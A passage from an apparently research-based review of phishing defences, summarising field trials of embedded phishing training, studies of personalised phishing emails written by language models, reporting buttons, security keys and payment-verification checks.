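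Collecting scammers' account details, which lets a bank block payments, therefore seems a better reason to run these bots than wasting scammers' time. How much the details help depends on how quickly the bank acts and whether victims were about to send money to that account. A bank could measure this by counting the payments it stopped to accounts that only a bot had uncovered. Neither CommBank nor Siadati and colleagues report such a count, and none of these projects has measured whether fewer people lost money.

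## Field experiments on phishing training and personalized lures

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks, a practice called embedded training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested it on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each employee received one simulated email in each of eight months in 2023. The trial used ten emails, in an order that varied between employees.

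The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. The control group saw an ordinary error page when they clicked a phishing link. The other four groups saw either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions, and each format was either generic or about the email the employee had just clicked.

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. After adjusting for the lure, the month and earlier clicks, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.905. This means that the odds of clicking (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were 9.5% lower with training. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.863 to 0.950, so the benefit is probably real, but the choice of lure mattered far more:

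| Lure | Untrained employees who clicked | Trained employees who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Changed vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten lures | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The trained column averages the four training groups. At the average rates, an email to 10,000 employees would get about 1,380 clicks without training and 1,200 with it.

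Across all groups, 30.8% of recipients clicked on the vacation policy email and 7.6% on the open enrolment email, though both concerned staff benefits. Switching from the first email to the second would cut clicks by 75% without any training.

The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. Many employees who avoided the early emails therefore clicked on a later one.

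### Why the lessons had little effect

Employees saw a lesson only if they clicked on an email, and about 10% clicked on a typical one. By the end of the trial, 9,049 of the roughly 15,800 people in the training groups had seen at least one lesson, some for the first time in the last month. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. Boredom with repeated training does not seem to explain the low completion rate, because employees completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones.

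Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking afterwards than those who had seen such a lesson but never finished one (odds ratio 0.809). The lesson may have taught them something, or people who finish an exercise about phishing may already be more careful. Random assignment does not settle this, because it determined who saw an interactive lesson but not who finished it.

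Ho and colleagues give some evidence that the interactive lesson itself helped. If people who finished lessons clicked less only because they were more careful, those who finished static lessons should also have clicked less, but they did not (odds ratio 1.059, not significantly different from 1). However, finishing a static lesson only required pressing a button at the bottom of the page, while finishing an interactive one required answering every question, so the people who finished interactive lessons may still have been more careful.

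Comparing everyone assigned to each format avoids this problem. Averaged over the ten lures, the click rate was 12.0% for employees assigned interactive lessons and 12.1% for those assigned static ones. So few people finished the interactive lessons that these averages could hide a benefit, but changing the format alone is unlikely to help an employer much.

The hospital also requires all employees to take an annual online security course. Earlier studies found that security quiz scores improve after such courses but fall back within months. If the course reduced clicking and that effect faded similarly, employees who had just taken it should have clicked less than those who had taken it a year before. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference. They had no untrained group for comparison, so they could not rule out a benefit that lasts all year, but the earlier studies make one unlikely.

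### Other evidence on training

An earlier trial found that employees assigned to training fell for simulated phishing more often than those who weren't. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. Each received eight simulated phishing emails, and a randomly chosen half saw a lesson page if they fell for one. The trained half clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks) and the untrained half on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks). Trained employees also more often went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password (2,730 times against 2,155).

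The lesson may have given people a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

Warnings above the emails worked much better in the same trial. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. But the company put warnings only on simulated phishing, so employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Warnings might work less well in normal use, where some would appear on legitimate mail.

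Ho and colleagues also discuss a smaller randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues, which found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees. According to Ho and colleagues, a later study by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small improvement, but trained employees did no better than those who had only received emails warning of consequences for future failures. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists, which can be done without a lesson.

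Employers often give more training to employees who repeatedly click on phishing emails. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined whether clicking once makes people more likely to click again or whether some people are more likely to click every time. The data came from 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked.

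Using statistical models, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They attribute most repeat clicking to stable differences between people, such as their jobs or technical skills. That explanation is consistent with the low estimate, but if the high estimate is right, the click and lesson would account for more than half of the gap. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the researchers could not measure what would have happened without it.

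The design of the lesson page seemed to matter. The increase was 6.2 points after a page with none of the features the researchers examined, 1.3 points after one that dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts, and close to zero after one that also urged people to report phishing. Marking the warning signs on a copy of the email, a common teaching method, was associated with slightly more repeat clicking. The university had not assigned the pages at random, and each page was paired with only one email, so differences between the emails could explain part of these results. An employer could cheaply test the effect of page design by randomly assigning different pages to people who click on the same email.

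*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable recent results. Over 12 months, more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner received more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicked a link, opened an attachment or entered information had to complete a short course before returning to work. The share of emails that led to such an action fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last quarter.

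The study had no untrained control group, and the emails changed from month to month. Each email fooled between 0% and 36% of its recipients, so a different mix could have produced much of the decline. About 70% of employees who fell for one email never fell for another, which Tóth and colleagues also attribute to the training. But only 5.1% of all the emails succeeded. If every email had that chance of success, an employee who learned nothing would still have a 77% chance (0.949⁵) of avoiding the next five.

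Tóth and colleagues made the course compulsory because Lain and colleagues had tested only voluntary lessons. Compulsory training could work better, since most people skip optional lessons. However, Ho and colleagues cite *Content, Nudges and Incentives* as evidence that compulsory training is no more effective. They also suspect that employees often click through required courses without paying attention.

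### Personalised emails written by language models

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university. Language models summarised the information they found online about 3,310 of these people and wrote each of them a matching email, such as a conference invitation. Each email cost about $0.03. Most of the others received either a generic password reset email written by a person or a generic survey invitation written by a language model. A researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending up to seven minutes on each.

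The paper reports click rates of 10.0% for the personalised AI emails and 3.9% for the generic ones, and concludes that personalisation almost tripled the rate. But most people who received the generic emails had no public information online, and they clicked less than those who did:

| Recipients | Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public information | Personalised by a language model | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
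| With public information | Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| With public information | Generic | 547 | 32 (5.9%) |
| Without public information | Generic | 3,106 | 112 (3.6%) |

Among people with public information, personalisation by a language model nearly doubled the click rate, from 5.9% to 10.4%. (The paper reports the second figure as 10.0% because it includes emails that were never delivered.) The researchers assigned these people at random to personalised or generic emails. The personal details may not explain the whole difference, because the personalised emails also had different topics. Ho and colleagues found that changing the topic of a generic email could move the click rate from 2% to 31%. A better test would send everyone the same invitation and vary only whether it included personal details.

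All of these rates are far below the 54% that AI-written emails reached in Heiding and colleagues' trial on 101 people. One reason may be that the university had warned its staff about the exercise and sent them training material a week before the first emails. Czybik and colleagues therefore expect higher click rates without a warning.

More public information about the target did not make the AI emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for people with the least information, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for those with the most. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details. People with long profiles may also be more cautious, though they were not significantly less likely to click on the generic emails.

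In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write eight simulated phishing emails for each of 180 working adults in the US, using information the participants had supplied. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. Each further level added more details, first the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. With each level, the odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28%, and ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by 2.4 points out of 100. Participants became suspicious when details were wrong or vague, or when the request came through an unusual channel.

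The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers do not show what they would do in a busy inbox. The answers do suggest that accuracy matters more than the number of details. Models that gather information from the web make mistakes, and Czybik and colleagues noticed that theirs sometimes mixed up people with similar names.

### Does training help against personal lures?

The trials by Ho and colleagues and by Lain and colleagues used generic emails, so they did not test whether training helps against personalized ones. Some of the emails in Tóth and colleagues' study included personal details such as the recipient's name, but that study had no control group. Czybik and colleagues sent highly personal emails, but every employee had received the training material, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

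Training may work less well against personalized lures. Hydari and colleagues found that a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 11.1 percentage points when both emails used the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or authority, and by 4.1 points when they shared none. People may be especially susceptible to particular kinds of email, and a model that writes a different email for each person could exploit this. But a habit of checking any unexpected request should work however personalized the email is.

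*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberGLA, a new training system aimed at AI-written phishing. It scans a person's email and uses a language model to choose lessons about the threats it finds. The researchers randomly divided 51 students into three groups. After 30 minutes of learning, the 18 CyberGLA users averaged 93.33 on a 25-question quiz, compared with 85.33 for the 18 users of the commercial training platform Mimecast and 82 for the 15 students with no training.

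If the scores are percentages, CyberGLA users answered about three more questions correctly than untrained students. The paper reports an improvement of 20–25%, but its averages imply about 14%. The students took the quiz right after the lessons, and the researchers did not send them phishing emails to see whether they clicked. Earlier training methods also raised quiz scores before larger trials found little effect on clicking, so the result is weak evidence that CyberGLA would protect users.

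A direct test would send both generic and personalised emails to randomly chosen trained and untrained employees, to see whether training reduces clicks on both kinds equally.

### Limiting the harm when someone clicks

In the campaigns Hydari and colleagues studied, employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails, but only 3.0% entered a password when prompted for one. A company can take advantage of this gap by removing dangerous emails quickly and making stolen passwords less useful.

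Reporting buttons help security teams catch phishing emails early. In Lain and colleagues' trial, about 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if 100 people in a company received the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it, probably one of them within five minutes. The security team could then delete the other copies before most people opened them.

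The reports created a manageable amount of extra work. Software handled most of the sorting, leaving IT staff about 1.5 emails a day to check in a company where 21,000 people had the reporting button. The reports were 68% accurate on average, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. In five months, they would have exposed 252 large phishing campaigns.

Personalised phishing is harder to stop through employee reports, because no two employees receive the same text. Francia and colleagues found that as the personal details increased, participants who would not click became less likely to report an email and more likely to delete it. The security team can still look for a shared sender or web address. The emails in Czybik and colleagues' study reused a small set of senders, which a filter could have recognised once someone reported them. Without that information, the university's filters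 flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails.

Phishing-resistant logins can protect an account even after an employee clicks. Ho and colleagues suggest that hardware security keys and password managers may be better investments than training. A security key is a small device that proves a user's identity only to the website where it was registered. If the vacation policy email leads to a fake login page, the key will not work at that address, and a stolen password is not enough to enter the real account. A code sent by text message is weaker because the employee can type it into the fake page. A password manager also will not fill in the password at the wrong address, although an employee can still copy it in.

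Czybik and colleagues likewise put technical protection first. They recommend requiring a second login step for all important services, limiting what each account can reach, and opening risky attachments in isolation. They also advise training people about personalised phishing and removing unnecessary personal details from public web pages. Removing only some details may not help much, since the people with the least public information were the most likely to click on the personalised emails.

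These login measures do not stop an employee from paying a fake invoice, because the attacker does not need a password for that. A company can require staff to call the supplier's known number before they accept new bank details, the same check a grandparent can use in a family emergency scam. None of the trials here tested such a rule, but unlike teaching people to spot lures, it does not depend on anyone becoming suspicious. It works best if the payment system holds the transfer until a second employee has confirmed the call, so that someone in a hurry cannot skip it.
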